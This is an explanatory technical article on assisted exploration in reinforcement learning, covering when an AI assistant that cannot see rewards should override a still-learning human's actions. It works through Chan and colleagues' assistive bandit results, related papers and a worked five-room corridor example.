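# Assisted exploration in Markov decision processes: when an AI should override a human's actions without knowing the human's goals

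## What is the problem, and who knows what?

Assisted exploration is a problem in reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that studies how a decision-maker learns from rewards by trial and error. A human acts repeatedly in a small, unfamiliar environment and learns from the rewards which actions are worth taking. An AI assistant sees where the human is and what the human does, but never sees the rewards. It can override the human by replacing the human's action with a different one, and the problem is to decide when it should.

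An override can lead the human to something good that they would never have found alone, or it can spoil an outcome that would have been fine. The assistant can't tell which is happening because it doesn't observe the human's rewards.

The problem comes from research on value alignment, the effort to get AI systems to act on people's goals when nobody has fully specified them. Much of the formal work assumes that the human knows the goal and the machine must learn it. *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, 2017) dropped that assumption and described games in which neither the human nor the machine knows the goal at the start and only the human sees the rewards. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) then studied a simpler case with no movement between states, where the same options come up every round. No published paper appears to solve the full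 problem, in which an override also changes the state the human reaches next. The definitions below are standard for the full problem. The override protocol comes from the bandit work, and the worked example at the end is calculated and has not been tested by experiment.

### A small world with restarts

The environment is a finite episodic Markov decision process, or MDP. For example, suppose someone who has just moved to a town drives out every evening to find dinner. The state is the street corner they are at, and the actions are the turnings they can take there. The dynamics are the probabilities of reaching each next corner, given the current corner and the turning. The reward is a number for how much they liked the result of that step. Each evening is an episode that starts from home and lasts at most $H$ steps, where $H$ is called the horizon. "Finite" means that one could list all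 the corners and turnings. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current corner and the turning, not on the route taken to get there.

Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, write this as a set of states, a set of actions, the horizon $H$, dynamics $P_h(s' \mid s,a)$ and rewards $r_h(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, where $h$ counts the steps within an episode. *Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning* (2025) uses the same set-up. (The example below has some small negative rewards. Nothing in the definitions depends on the range.)

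A policy is a rule that names an action for every state and step, $a = \pi_h(s)$: at the station, turn left. Its value is the total reward it brings on average from some point to the end of the episode:

$$V_h^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h'=h}^{H} r_{h'}\big(s_{h'}, \pi_{h'}(s_{h'})\big) \,\Big|\, s_h = s\right]$$

In the town, this is how good the rest of the evening will be from this corner for someone who sticks to the rule. The action-value, or Q-value, is the same quantity for one particular turning, with the rule taking over afterwards:

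$$Q_h^{\pi}(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}^{\pi}(s')$$

No reward can be earned after the episode ends, so $V_{H+1}^{\pi} = 0$. $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the values under the best possible policy. Then $V_h^*(s) = \max_a Q_h^*(s,a)$, and anyone with the table of $Q^*$ could behave perfectly by choosing the action with the largest value at each corner. Someone who knows the dynamics and the rewards can easily compute that table by working backwards from the last step. The newcomer knows neither and has to learn by driving around.

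What the learning costs is the regret. Over $K$ episodes, with $\pi_k$ the policy in episode $k$ and $s_1^k$ its starting state,

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[V_1^*(s_1^k) - V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1^k)\right]$$

Regret is the sum, over all evenings, of how much worse each evening was than the best one available. With an assistant involved, $\pi_k$ is the policy that the human and the assistant carry out together, so a bad override adds to the regret just as a bad choice by the human does.

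### A learner who settles too early

The standard simple model of such a learner is Q-learning. The learner keeps a table of guesses $Q(s,a)$ and, after each step, moves one guess towards what just happened:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the guess. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same rule but includes a discount on later rewards, which isn't needed when episodes are short.

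The rule only improves guesses about actions that somebody takes. So the learner has to explore, meaning that they sometimes take an action for what it will reveal and not for the reward they expect from it. The crudest recipe is "ε-greedy": with probability $\varepsilon$ pick an action at random, and otherwise take the one that looks best. With $|A|$ actions to choose from, this gives

$$\Pr(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} 1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/|A| & \text{for the best-looking action}\\ \varepsilon/|A| & \text{for each of the others}\end{cases}$$

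In the town: the usual turning most evenings, a whim once in a while.

A human whose whims are too rare under-explores. In Chan's example, a human chooses between tea and coffee each day and likes only one of them. The human starts out expecting a value of −1 from both and always picks the drink with the higher expected value. Whichever drink comes first turns out better than −1, even if it gives no pleasure, so the human never tries the other. Half the time, the human drinks the wrong one for life.

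Exploration becomes much harder when actions also move the agent between states. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) compares the two settings. In a bandit, which has no states to move between, the regret of ε-greedy exploration grows like $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ for the best methods, which is slow but tolerable. A "combination lock" is a chain of states in which one action moves forward, the other ends the episode with no reward, and the only reward comes after $H$ correct choices in a row. Here ε-greedy needs on the order of $2^H$ episodes to find the reward.

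Jin and colleagues give a matching result for Q-learning itself. In some episodic MDPs, Q-learning that starts its value estimates at zero and explores ε-greedily has regret at least of order $\min\{T, |A|^{H/2}\}$, where $T is now the total number of steps. The learner therefore keeps losing reward at the full rate until the number of steps is exponential in the horizon. They also prove that Q-learning does well, with regret of about $\sqrt{H^3 |S||A|T}$ for $|S|$ states, if the estimates start high and rarely tried actions get a bonus, so the failure comes from the exploration rather than the update rule.

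People may not learn like this. Chan and colleagues list their use of simple bandit strategies in place of real human behaviour as a significant limitation, and a Q-learner in an MDP is at least as much of a simplification. The Q-learner is useful for making the argument exact, but it shouldn't be taken as evidence of how people learn.

### What happens on each step

Now put the assistant in the car. On every step of every episode:

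1. The human and the assistant both see the current state.
2. The human proposes an action, based on their own estimates so far.
3. The assistant lets the proposed action pass or replaces it with another.
4. The environment moves to a new state, according to the action that was in fact executed.
5. The human alone sees the reward, and updates the estimate for the executed action.

Apart from the fourth step this is the protocol of Chan and colleagues, whose bandit has no state to move.

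The fifth step assumes that the human learns as readily from an action the AI imposes as from one they chose, and the whole idea depends on this assumption. It holds for a Q-learner, because the update uses the state, action, reward and next state, regardless of who picked the action. A real person might disregard a dinner they never asked for, or blame the car. To the extent that they do, they learn less from overrides.

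The order of steps 2 and 3 is also a choice. In the order given, the assistant sees the proposed action before it decides, much as a car's software can detect which way the driver is turning the wheel and still steer the other way. Chan and colleagues liken this to teleoperation, where a person operates a machine remotely but the machine makes the final decision. With this order, the assistant loses no information by overriding the human, because it has already learned what the human wanted to do.

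In preemptive interaction, the assistant goes first. It either acts or lets the human act, and it finds out what the human would have done only if it lets them act. For example, a service that leaves dinner on the doorstep at six o'clock never learns what the household was about to cook. Each override therefore uses up a chance to watch the human, which is the only way this assistant can learn what the human likes. Chan uses this setup in one of his examples and adds a small penalty for leaving the choice to the human, to give the assistant a reason to act.

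Robotics has the same two versions of the problem, with the roles reversed. In *MILE* (2025), a human expert takes over from a learning robot and has to decide whether to step in without seeing what the robot was about to do. The paper's reason for this setup is that a robot can't realistically check every action with a person. That reason also applies to an assistant in a busy human's life, so the preemptive version may well be more realistic, even if helping is easier in the other.

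### Who is in the dark about what

In every row of the table, the assistant doesn't know the reward, but it may or may not know the dynamics. The human may or may not know the dynamics, and may or may not know the reward before experiencing it.

| Setting | Human knows the dynamics | Human knows the reward | Assistant knows the dynamics | What an override can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | yes | yes | yes | Corrects slips; the human has nothing to discover |
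| Known goal, unknown map | no | yes | yes | A route the human would not have found |
| Cooperative reinforcement learning | yes | no | yes | A taste of an option the human neglects |
| The corridor (below) | no | no | yes | A route to an option the human has never tried |
| Everybody new in town | no | no | no | Untried actions, with no idea where they lead |

The top row is the assistance game, the usual model in alignment research, in which the human and the assistant share a reward function that only the human knows. For example, in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a robot watches the human's action, updates its belief about the objective and then moves. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), the human's policy takes the goal as an input, while the assistant's policy takes only the history of play.

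In an assistance game, the human's policy takes the goal as an input. Here the human doesn't know the goal, so their policy takes their record of past rewards instead. If they walk past a restaurant, it may be because they have never been inside, whereas in an assistance game walking past would be evidence about how much they like it.

Overriding is useful when the human lacks some experience that would change their choices and is unlikely to get it unaided, and when the assistant has something to contribute that the human lacks. The first two conditions rule out the top row, except for correcting slips, and also humans who already explore well. When Chan trained an assistant alongside a simulated human who followed a near-optimal bandit strategy, the assistant ended up almost never intervening. The obvious thing for the assistant to contribute is knowledge of the dynamics, which makes the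 fourth row the most promising. In the last row, the assistant doesn't know the dynamics either. It could still track which actions nobody has tried and push the human toward them, but without knowing whether they are dangerous.

A large literature covers the opposite case, in which a machine receives the help. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*, review methods in which an outside source, most often a human or another artificial agent, speeds up a machine's learning, sometimes by changing its actions directly. Advisers in this work commonly know something about the task's goal. In one case that Bignold and colleagues describe, the designers of a program that learns to ride a bicycle knew where the target was, so they could give the program extra reward for heading towards it. Such methods may not carry over to the assistant in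 the corridor, which knows where everything is but not which things are targets.

### The corridor

The example that will serve from here on has five rooms in a row. Every episode begins in the first. In each room the human has two actions:

- Leave. This pays 0.1 and ends the episode.
- Go on to the next room. This costs 0.01.

A final room follows the fifth. Entering it gives the human a reward of 1 and ends the episode, but neither party knows this value in advance. The horizon is therefore 5. Walking the whole way earns $1 - 5 \times 0.01 = 0.95$, while leaving at once earns 0.1, so the best policy is to go on in every room.

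The human starts with an estimate of 0.1 for leaving, which is correct, and 0 for going on. They take the action with the higher estimate, except that with probability 0.1 they pick one of the two at random. Half of those random picks are to leave, so the human goes on with probability 0.05 in each room.

Experience confirms the human's habit of leaving early, because they correctly learn that going one room further and then leaving is slightly worse than leaving now. If the human goes on from the first room by chance, the update moves their estimate for going on towards the step's reward of $-0.01$ plus the best they expect from the second room, $-0.01 + 0.1 = 0.09$. However often this happens, the estimate can't rise above 0.09, and leaving is worth 0.1. The same holds in rooms two, three and four. In room five, the estimate stays at 0 until the human has walked through the far door.

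The chance of going on therefore stays at 0.05 in every room, episode after episode, until the first visit to the last room. The probability of getting there in any one episode is

$$0.05^5 = 0.0000003125,$$

which is once in 3.2 million episodes. At one episode a day the average wait is close to 8,800 years. Over a thousand episodes the chance of even a single visit is about 1 in 3,200, and the human will almost certainly have lost some 850 units of reward by then, at 0.85 or so per episode.

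A human who tossed a coin in each of the five rooms would reach the end once in 32 episodes. Preferring the action that looks better makes discovery 100,000 times rarer than that. A hopeful human, who started with an estimate of 1 for going on in every room and made the same random picks, would reach the last room in the first episode about 77 per cent of the time. But the assistant cannot edit the human's estimates and can only change what the human does.

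The published problem closest to the corridor is the "deep-sea" problem of Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, which Störck and colleagues still use as a test of exploration. A diver sinks through a square grid of $N$ rows, moving left or right at each step. Each move right along the diagonal carries a small penalty, and the chest at the far end is equally likely to hold treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1. A diver who takes the best-looking action with some random variation needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes to find out what the chest holds. A diver who assumes it holds treasure until proven wrong needs at most $N$ episodes, most of them spent working out which of the two controls means "right", and would need only one if the controls were known.

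Like that last diver, an assistant that knows the corridor's layout knows the route. It can take the human to the last room with five overrides in one episode. Unlike the diver, who sees what is in the chest, the assistant will not see what the human finds, and it cannot work this out in advance by watching. If the last room were worth −1, the human's behaviour before the first visit would follow exactly the same probabilities as it does now, because their estimates come from rewards they have already received, and none of those came from the last room. Even a million episodes of proposed actions before that visit would not tell the assistant whether the human will like the room. After the visit, it can judge only from the human's later choices.

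## What can an AI learn from a human who is still learning?

Once the human in the corridor has visited the last room, the assistant can use their proposals as evidence of what they found there. The quality of that evidence depends on how the human learns. Most work on this question assumes a world with only one state.

In the town, this means the newcomer no longer drives. Every evening, the newcomer starts on the same street, picks one of $N$ restaurants, and goes home. This problem is called the multi-armed bandit, and each option is an "arm". Arm $k$ gives an average reward of $\mu_k$, and the best arm gives an average of $\mu^*$, so the regret after $T$ evenings is $\sum_k (\mu^* - \mu_k)\,T_k$, where $T_k$ is the number of dinners at restaurant $k$.

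Chan and colleagues put the assistant into this world, with the protocol described earlier. Write $h_t$ for the arm the human proposes in round $t$, $a_t$ for the arm the assistant executes and $r_t$ for the reward. The difference between the two players lies in what each can base a choice on:

$$h_t \text{ depends on } (a_1, r_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \text{ depends on } (h_1, a_1, \ldots, h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, h_t)$$

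There are no rewards in the assistant's list. Anything it finds out about them, it finds out from the proposals.

The assistant can always match the human's solo performance by accepting every action the human proposes, but it can't do better than an ideal bandit player who sees the rewards. Chan and colleagues ask how much of the gap between these two levels of performance an assistant can close, and for which humans. Their results cover problems with one state, and most of their proofs are sketches.

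### Copying works only if the human already knows

Suppose the human knows which restaurant is best but sometimes proposes another by mistake. Each proposal is an independent draw in which arm $i$ has probability $f_i$, and the best arm $j^*$ has the highest probability. The assistant executes whichever arm the human has proposed most often so far.

This assistant goes wrong in round $t$ only if some worse arm has at least as many proposals as the best one. A standard tail bound (Chernoff's) puts the probability of that for arm $i$ at no more than $e^{-t(\sqrt{f_{j^*}}-\sqrt{f_i})^2}$. These probabilities shrink geometrically, so their sum over all future rounds is finite:

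$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)] \le \sum_{i \neq j^*} \frac{\mu^* - \mu_i}{\big(\sqrt{f_{j^*}} - \sqrt{f_i}\big)^2}$$

The bound doesn't depend on $T$. If two restaurants' values differ by 1 and the human names the better one 95 per cent of the time, the human and the AI together lose less than 1.8 units of reward in total, however long they go on. At 55 per cent, the bound is about 200. Someone who has to learn the values from rewards can't guarantee a bound independent of $T$, because every bandit strategy has regret that grows at least like $\log T$ on some bandits.

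Suppose the same assistant now helps a human who is still learning. A familiar restaurant is always worth 0.5, and a new one is worth 1 on seven evenings out of ten and 0 on the others. The new one is better, at 0.7 on average. The human is greedy, meaning that they always propose the restaurant with the best average so far, and they happen to start with the new one.

The first dinner at the new place is bad three times in ten. When that happens, the human's average for the new place is 0, so they propose the familiar one. The assistant has now counted one proposal for each place. If it breaks ties in favour of the latest proposal, it accepts, and neither of them learns anything more about the new place. The human keeps proposing the familiar place, its lead in the count grows, and the pair loses 0.2 every evening from then on.

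Chan and colleagues prove that in some bandits like this one, with one known and one unknown arm, the pair's average regret per round does not go to zero. With positive probability, the greedy human and the copying assistant both pick the known arm in the same round, after which they always pick it. This is harmful when the unknown arm is better, as it is here.

A greedy human would get stuck in this example even without the assistant. Left alone, a human who occasionally acts on a whim would eventually go back to the new place and revise their opinion. But the copying assistant treats each whim as a mistake and overrides it. By preventing this exploration, the assistant can do worse than no assistant.

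### Forcing each arm at a thinning rate

The assistant can fix this by exploring on a schedule. It reserves some rounds for each arm and executes that arm in those rounds, whatever the human proposes. In all other rounds, it still executes the human's most frequent proposal. Each arm must have infinitely many reserved rounds, but the share of all rounds that are reserved must shrink to zero.

For example, the assistant could take over on evenings 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, trying each restaurant in turn. It would then override the human on 100 of the first 10,000 evenings (1 per cent) and 1,000 of the first million (0.1 per cent).

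Chan and colleagues show that this makes the pair "consistent", meaning that average regret per round goes to zero, as long as the human proposes the arm with the best record more often than any other arm. Because the reserved rounds never run out, the human's average for every arm converges to its true value. From some point on, the arm with the best record is the best arm, and the human proposes it most often. Eventually it also leads the assistant's count. The reserved rounds reduce the total reward, but they become so rare that their effect on the average goes to zero.

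The tea and coffee drinker from the first section meets this condition. They never try the other drink on their own, but once the assistant has served them both drinks often enough, they will ask for the right one.

The result is weak in some respects. Consistency concerns only the limit, so a consistent pair can still waste decades. The condition also requires the human to learn from the forced dinners exactly as they would from their own choices. But it doesn't require the human to explore at all, or the assistant to know anything about the restaurants.

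### A bad learner who is easy to help

It seems natural to expect that the better the human learns alone, the better the pair will do. Chan and colleagues give a counterexample.

Suppose every reward is either 0 or 1. A human who follows "win-stay-lose-shift", an old strategy, proposes the last arm again if it gave a reward of 1, and proposes one of the others at random if it gave 0. Without the AI's help, this human never stops switching between arms. If there are two arms, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, the human leaves the better arm after 10% of visits and the worse arm after 40%. In the long run, they therefore choose the worse arm a fifth of the time, and lose an average of 0.06 per round compared with always choosing the better one.

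With an assistant, the same habit gives everything away. The assistant knows which arm it executed last. If the human proposes that arm again, it paid 1. If the human proposes anything else, it paid 0. A possible run with three restaurants:

| Evening | Human proposes | What the assistant can infer | Assistant executes | Reward (only the human sees it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pizza | nothing yet | Pizza | 1 |
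| 2 | Pizza | pizza paid 1 | Thai | 0 |
| 3 | Curry | Thai paid 0 | Pizza | 0 |
| 4 | Thai | pizza paid 0 | Curry | 1 |
| 5 | Curry | curry paid 1 | Curry | … |

On evening 4 the human proposes Thai food, which disappointed them two days earlier. The AI can't learn what the human likes from this proposal, but it can infer exactly how the previous evening's pizza turned out.

The assistant learns each reward one round late but before it chooses the next arm, so it has the same history of arms and rewards as any bandit player. It can run the best known bandit algorithm, using the human's proposals only to infer past rewards, not to decide which arm to pull. The pair's regret then equals the optimal regret for someone who sees the rewards directly.

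To learn from the human's choices, the assistant must see each one before overriding it. The human must react to the dinner they actually had, not the one they asked for, and must always follow the rule, because a person who sometimes repeats an order out of habit would mislead the assistant. The rewards must also take only a few values, since a choice among three restaurants can't encode a reward with a hundred possible values.

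### How much the proposals have to carry

The general version of this point uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much seeing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Suppose every arm is equally likely to be the best, and the assistant picks a wrong arm in round $t$ with probability at most $f(t)$. Chan and colleagues prove that the proposals up to that round must then satisfy

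$$I(j^*; h_1, \ldots, h_t) \ge (1 - f(t))\log_2 N - 1$$

At the start there are $\log_2 N$ bits of uncertainty about which arm is best. By Fano's inequality, if the assistant can name the best arm with error at most $f$ after seeing the proposals, at most $1 + f\log_2(N-1)$ bits of uncertainty remain. The proposals must have supplied at least the difference. With 16 restaurants and an assistant that is right nine times in ten, they supplied at least $0.9 \times 4 - 1 = 2.6$ bits.

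The bound is loose for small problems. With four arms and an assistant that is right half the time, the bound is zero bits, so it rules nothing out. It is also only a necessary condition, so a team can perform poorly even when the proposals are informative.

A corollary more useful for assisted exploration is that the human's proposals must also carry the same number of bits of information about their past rewards, because the human can only pass on what they have experienced. If the human has never tried an arm, the assistant can't learn its value from them. Chan and colleagues conclude that an assistant that only guesses the best arm each round and pulls it can't reach regret of order $\log T$, because it doesn't get the human to sample enough.

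### What ordinary learners reveal

Most people don't play win-stay-lose-shift, so it matters how much an observer can learn about the rewards by watching a more typical learner. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied this as the "inverse bandit" problem and proved that the less the learner explores, the worse any observer's estimate of the rewards must be.

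*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) restates the bound. If the learner tries arm $a$ an expected $N_a$ times, the observer's expected error about the arm's value is at least $\frac{1}{16}\min\{1/\sqrt{N_a}, 1\}$. A good learner tries a bad arm only about $\log T$ times in $T$ rounds, so the observer learns about that arm slowly, and going from a thousand rounds to a million lowers the bound by less than a third.

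Petriconi and colleagues therefore go after something else: what the learner currently believes. They consider learners who choose at random but favour arms that look good, so that the probability of arm $a$ is $q_a = v\big((\mu_a - \kappa)/\sigma_a\big)$. Here $\mu_a$ is now the learner's estimate for the arm, $\sigma_a$ is their uncertainty about it, $v$ is a fixed increasing function, and $\kappa$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. An observer who knows $q$ can run this backwards, and $\kappa$ cancels when comparing two arms:

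$$\mu_b - \mu_a = \sigma_b\, v^{-1}(q_b) - \sigma_a\, v^{-1}(q_a)$$

The observer can work out $\sigma$ from how often the learner has tried each arm, given the learner's starting uncertainty and the noise in the rewards.

The reconstruction becomes less reliable as the learner settles on an action, because small errors in the estimated probabilities then cause large errors in $v^{-1}$. If $v$ is the normal distribution function, mistaking a probability of 0.50 for 0.51 shifts $v^{-1}$ by 0.025, while mistaking 0.001 for 0.011 shifts it by 0.8, about thirty times as much. Petriconi and colleagues therefore attempt the reconstruction only in rounds where the learner is still wavering between actions. Even in those rounds, it fails for the ε-greedy human in the corridor, whose probabilities depend on which action looks best but not on how much better it looks.

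*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives a result that also holds when there are several states. It applies to a "no-regret" learner, whose regret $f(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$. If an observer predicts that the best action in each state is whatever the learner last did there, the predictions lose at most $|S| + f(T)$ in total, where $|S|$ is the number of states. This is because the predictions repeat the learner's choices with a delay.

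That guarantees performance about as good as the learner's, which doesn't help when the learner is stuck. An observer who copied the human in the corridor would conclude that leaving is best.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that the observer can't recover the full reward function from a no-regret learner. Someone who always orders pizza might be indifferent between all the dishes or might hate everything else, and their orders look the same in both cases. An assistant therefore can't tell how much the person would lose if it made them order curry. The observer can learn more if the learner is "Boltzmann-rational", choosing each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value, since such a person keeps ordering the less-liked dishes at rates that reveal how much they like them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider only an observer who watches, and leave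 open what one could gain by acting through the learner.

### The simulations

Chan and colleagues tested their theory on simulated humans in a bandit with four arms and 50 rounds. Each arm paid 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise, and they drew the four probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 for every new game. They used five kinds of learner:

- ε-greedy, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.
- Win-stay-lose-shift.
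- Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the results so far.
- UCL (upper-credible limit), which favours uncertain arms and adds noise. Other researchers have used it to model people's behaviour in bandit tasks.
- The Gittins index, which is the optimal strategy for a closely related problem with no fixed end.

A sixth human, for comparison, already knew the best arm and chose at random a tenth of the time.

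In a warm-up experiment, an observer watched five choices and then estimated the four probabilities. The score was the log-density that the observer's belief gave to the true values, so an observer who knew nothing would score 0. With the correct model of the human, the observer scored 0.49 for the ε-greedy learner and 0.95 for win-stay-lose-shift. When the observer assumed that the human already knew the best arm, these scores fell to −0.23 and 0.13. For three of the five learners the score was negative, so the observer would have scored higher by ignoring the choices.

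For the main experiment they trained a separate assistant for each kind of human. Each assistant was a small recurrent neural network that received the last executed arm and the new proposal as inputs in each round. Training took 100 iterations of 5,000 simulated games, or half a million games per assistant. The rewards were available during training because the humans and their tastes were simulated, but in the test games the assistant had only the proposals.

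The table shows the change in total reward over the 50 rounds, compared with the same human playing alone. Each row is an assistant, named after the human it trained with, and each column is a human it was then paired with.

| Assistant trained on | Meets ε-greedy | Meets win-stay-lose-shift | Meets Thompson | Meets UCL | Meets Gittins | Meets a human who knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | **2.13** | 0.94 | 0.33 | 1.76 | −1.09 | 0.24 |
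| Win-stay-lose-shift | −0.60 | **3.75** | 0.66 | −1.19 | −0.28 | 1.17 |
| Thompson | −2.18 | 0.80 | **0.60** | 2.51 | −0.77 | 1.24 |
| UCL | −2.20 | 0.10 | 0.44 | **2.43** | −0.85 | 1.28 |
| Gittins | −0.11 | −2.21 | −1.53 | 0.74 | **−0.71** | −3.09 |
| A human who knows | −3.95 | −1.97 | −0.19 | 1.28 | −1.50 | **1.46** |

With the right model (in bold), the assistant helped every learner except the Gittins player, who had almost nothing to gain and did slightly worse. Chan and colleagues attribute that loss to imperfect training. Win-stay-lose-shift, the worst-behaved learner in theory, gained the most. With help, its regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided strategy.

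An assistant with the wrong model of the human may help or harm. Excluding the Gittins players and the human who already knows the best arm, there are 16 cases in which a learner was paired with an assistant trained on a different learner. The assistant helped in 9 and did harm in 7. The ε-greedy human, the one most like the human in the corridor, lost reward with every assistant except the one trained for them. With the assistant that assumed they already knew the best arm, they lost almost 4 units of reward out of a possible 50.

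The first row is encouraging, though it's only one row of one table. The assistant trained on ε-greedy humans helped all four learners who had room to improve. Chan and colleagues find this intriguing but don't explain it. One possible reason is that ε-greedy humans explore far too little, so an assistant trained with them has to learn to explore on their behalf, which also helps other learners.

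They also checked the information bound by measuring how much the human's first five proposals revealed about the best arm, across a range of human strategies that included more and less random versions of ε-greedy and Thompson sampling. The more these proposals revealed, the lower the pair's regret, with a correlation of −0.82. Less random humans were generally easier to help.

People have biases as well as learning strategies. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, simulated a human who avoids risky options. They made the assistant's task easier by showing it a label for each reward, though not the reward's value, and by giving it the exact parameters of the human's bias. In a bandit where the risky arm was better, the human earned 81.98 alone and 84.12 with the assistant, a difference that was not quite statistically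 significant ($p = 0.058$), while an unbiased player earned 100.44. Where the safe arm was better, the human's bias happened to favor the right arm, but the assistant still corrected for it and lowered the return from 161.41 to 159.18, a statistically significant drop.

None of these experiments involved a real person. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, because so much depends on the model of the human.

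### Explore, observe, exploit

Chan and colleagues repeated the main experiment with preemptive interaction, where the assistant has to give up its turn to see the human's choice. Assistance still helped the ε-greedy, win-stay-lose-shift and UCL learners. But win-stay-lose-shift lost much of its appeal, because each choice the human makes to inform the assistant is now also carried out, and the human gets the result.

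Since this assistant has to choose between acting and watching, its strategy is easy to see in the record of a game. The trained assistants went through three phases:

1. Explore. The assistant picks arms evenly, so that the human gets a fair taste of each.
2. Observe. It steps back and lets the human choose for a while.
3. Exploit. It takes over again and executes the arm it now believes is best, until the game ends.

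The assistant learned to explore first and then watch the human through training for total reward, without anyone programming that order. Watching first would waste rounds, because the choices of a human who has tried only one restaurant give no information about the others. Exploring is also more useful early, since a discovery in the last round comes too late to use. The assistant trained on a human who already knew the best arm skipped exploring and went straight to watching.

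*Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar result for a recommender system that suggests one item at a time to a user who can refuse. The user rejects an item only if their experience shows that another is clearly better. The system receives only the acceptance or rejection, not a measure of how much the user enjoyed the item. Its algorithm suggests items from the whole range until the user has accepted enough of them, and only then starts to drop the ones the user rejects.

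They also showed that a system that can't see the rewards needs on the order of $1/\delta$ suggestions to find the best item with a probability of error of at most $\delta$, and that no algorithm can do better. If the system could see the rewards, $\log(1/\delta)$ would be enough. Cutting the error from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about ten times as many suggestions, compared with one and a half times as many if the rewards are visible. The system needs the extra suggestions because it depends on the user's judgement, and an inexperienced user can dismiss the best item after a run of bad luck.

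The follow-up paper, *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022), concludes that a recommender should show people a diverse range of items so that their feedback becomes informed. Unlike the human in the corridor, the user Yao and colleagues describe can reject what the AI chooses.

### When the human is informed from the start

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest recent guarantees for learning to assist, but for a different problem, an assistance game that repeats for $T$ rounds. In each round, the human sees their current preference $\theta_t$ and takes an action $x_t$. The assistant sees $x_t$ but not $\theta_t$, and responds with $y_t$. Both receive the reward $r(x_t, y_t; \theta_t)$, which is between 0 and 1.

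Suppose the newcomer's kitchen has two buttons, and each evening the newcomer is in one of five moods. The newcomer knows their mood, but the pair has never agreed on a code for which button means which dinner, and has to work one out by using the buttons.

Let $\pi$ be a fixed rule by which the human turns moods into button presses, and $\phi$ a fixed rule by which the assistant turns presses into dinners. The assistance regret compares what the pair earned with the best such code, chosen in hindsight:

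$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi,\,\phi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi(\theta_t), \phi(\pi(\theta_t)); \theta_t\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t; \theta_t)$$

The factor $\alpha$ is there because finding the best code is computationally hard. With two buttons and five moods, the task is to pick the two dinners that please the most moods, and no known efficient method always finds the best answer for large versions of this problem. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, for any $\alpha$ above $1 - 1/e$ (about 0.63), no efficient algorithm can keep this regret growing more slowly than $T$ unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

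For $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, the paper gives efficient algorithms for the human and the assistant with regret of order $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the two agree beforehand on how sequences of button presses will represent codes, the regret falls to order $\sqrt{T}$, which is the best possible. In both cases the regret per round goes to zero, so in the long run the pair earns at least 63 per cent of what the best code would have earned. The method relies on the human changing their code rarely and the assistant adapting quickly when they do.

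The guarantee requires that the human follow the prescribed algorithm and that the sequence of preferences be fixed before play begins. If later preferences can depend on what the pair does, there are games with three preferences and two human actions in which any pair of learners loses at least $T/6$.

The assistant also sees the reward after every round, which removes the problem Chan and colleagues were trying to solve. If the assistant in their bandit saw the rewards, it could play the bandit itself and ignore the human. The 2026 algorithms solve a coordination problem in which the human already knows their own tastes, and the guarantees don't apply to a human who is still learning them. The paper lists long interactions under a fixed preference as future work, which would be closer to the corridor.

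### What a single state leaves out

Chan and colleagues call their model's lack of states a significant limitation. It matters in the corridor, where the AI needs five overrides in a row to let the human try an option that would take only one override in a bandit.

Suppose the assistant adapts the timetable from the bandit by forcing "go on" with probability 0.1 in each room, independently, and otherwise lets the human choose. The human then goes on with probability $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.145$ in each room, and reaches the end with probability $0.145^5$, or about once in 15,600 episodes. If the assistant instead forced "go on" in every room in one episode out of ten, the human would reach the end more than 1,500 times as often. Occasionally trying every action in every state is therefore not enough, and exploration in an MDP has to be planned as a route.

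The human also learns less from one visit to the end of the corridor than a bandit player learns from trying a good arm. The bandit player knows at once that the arm is worth choosing, but in the corridor the Q-learning update carries information about the reward back only one room per trip. The first visit to the end raises the human's estimate in room five, the next trip raises it in room four, and so on. The human has to set out from room one at least five times before their estimate there reflects the reward at the end.

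The human's proposals also become harder to interpret. In a bandit, the assistant can decode win-stay-lose-shift by comparing the new proposal with the last executed arm, because the human faces the same choice each time. After an override in the corridor, the human is in another room and the next proposal is about that room, so the assistant can't compare it with the last action in the same way.

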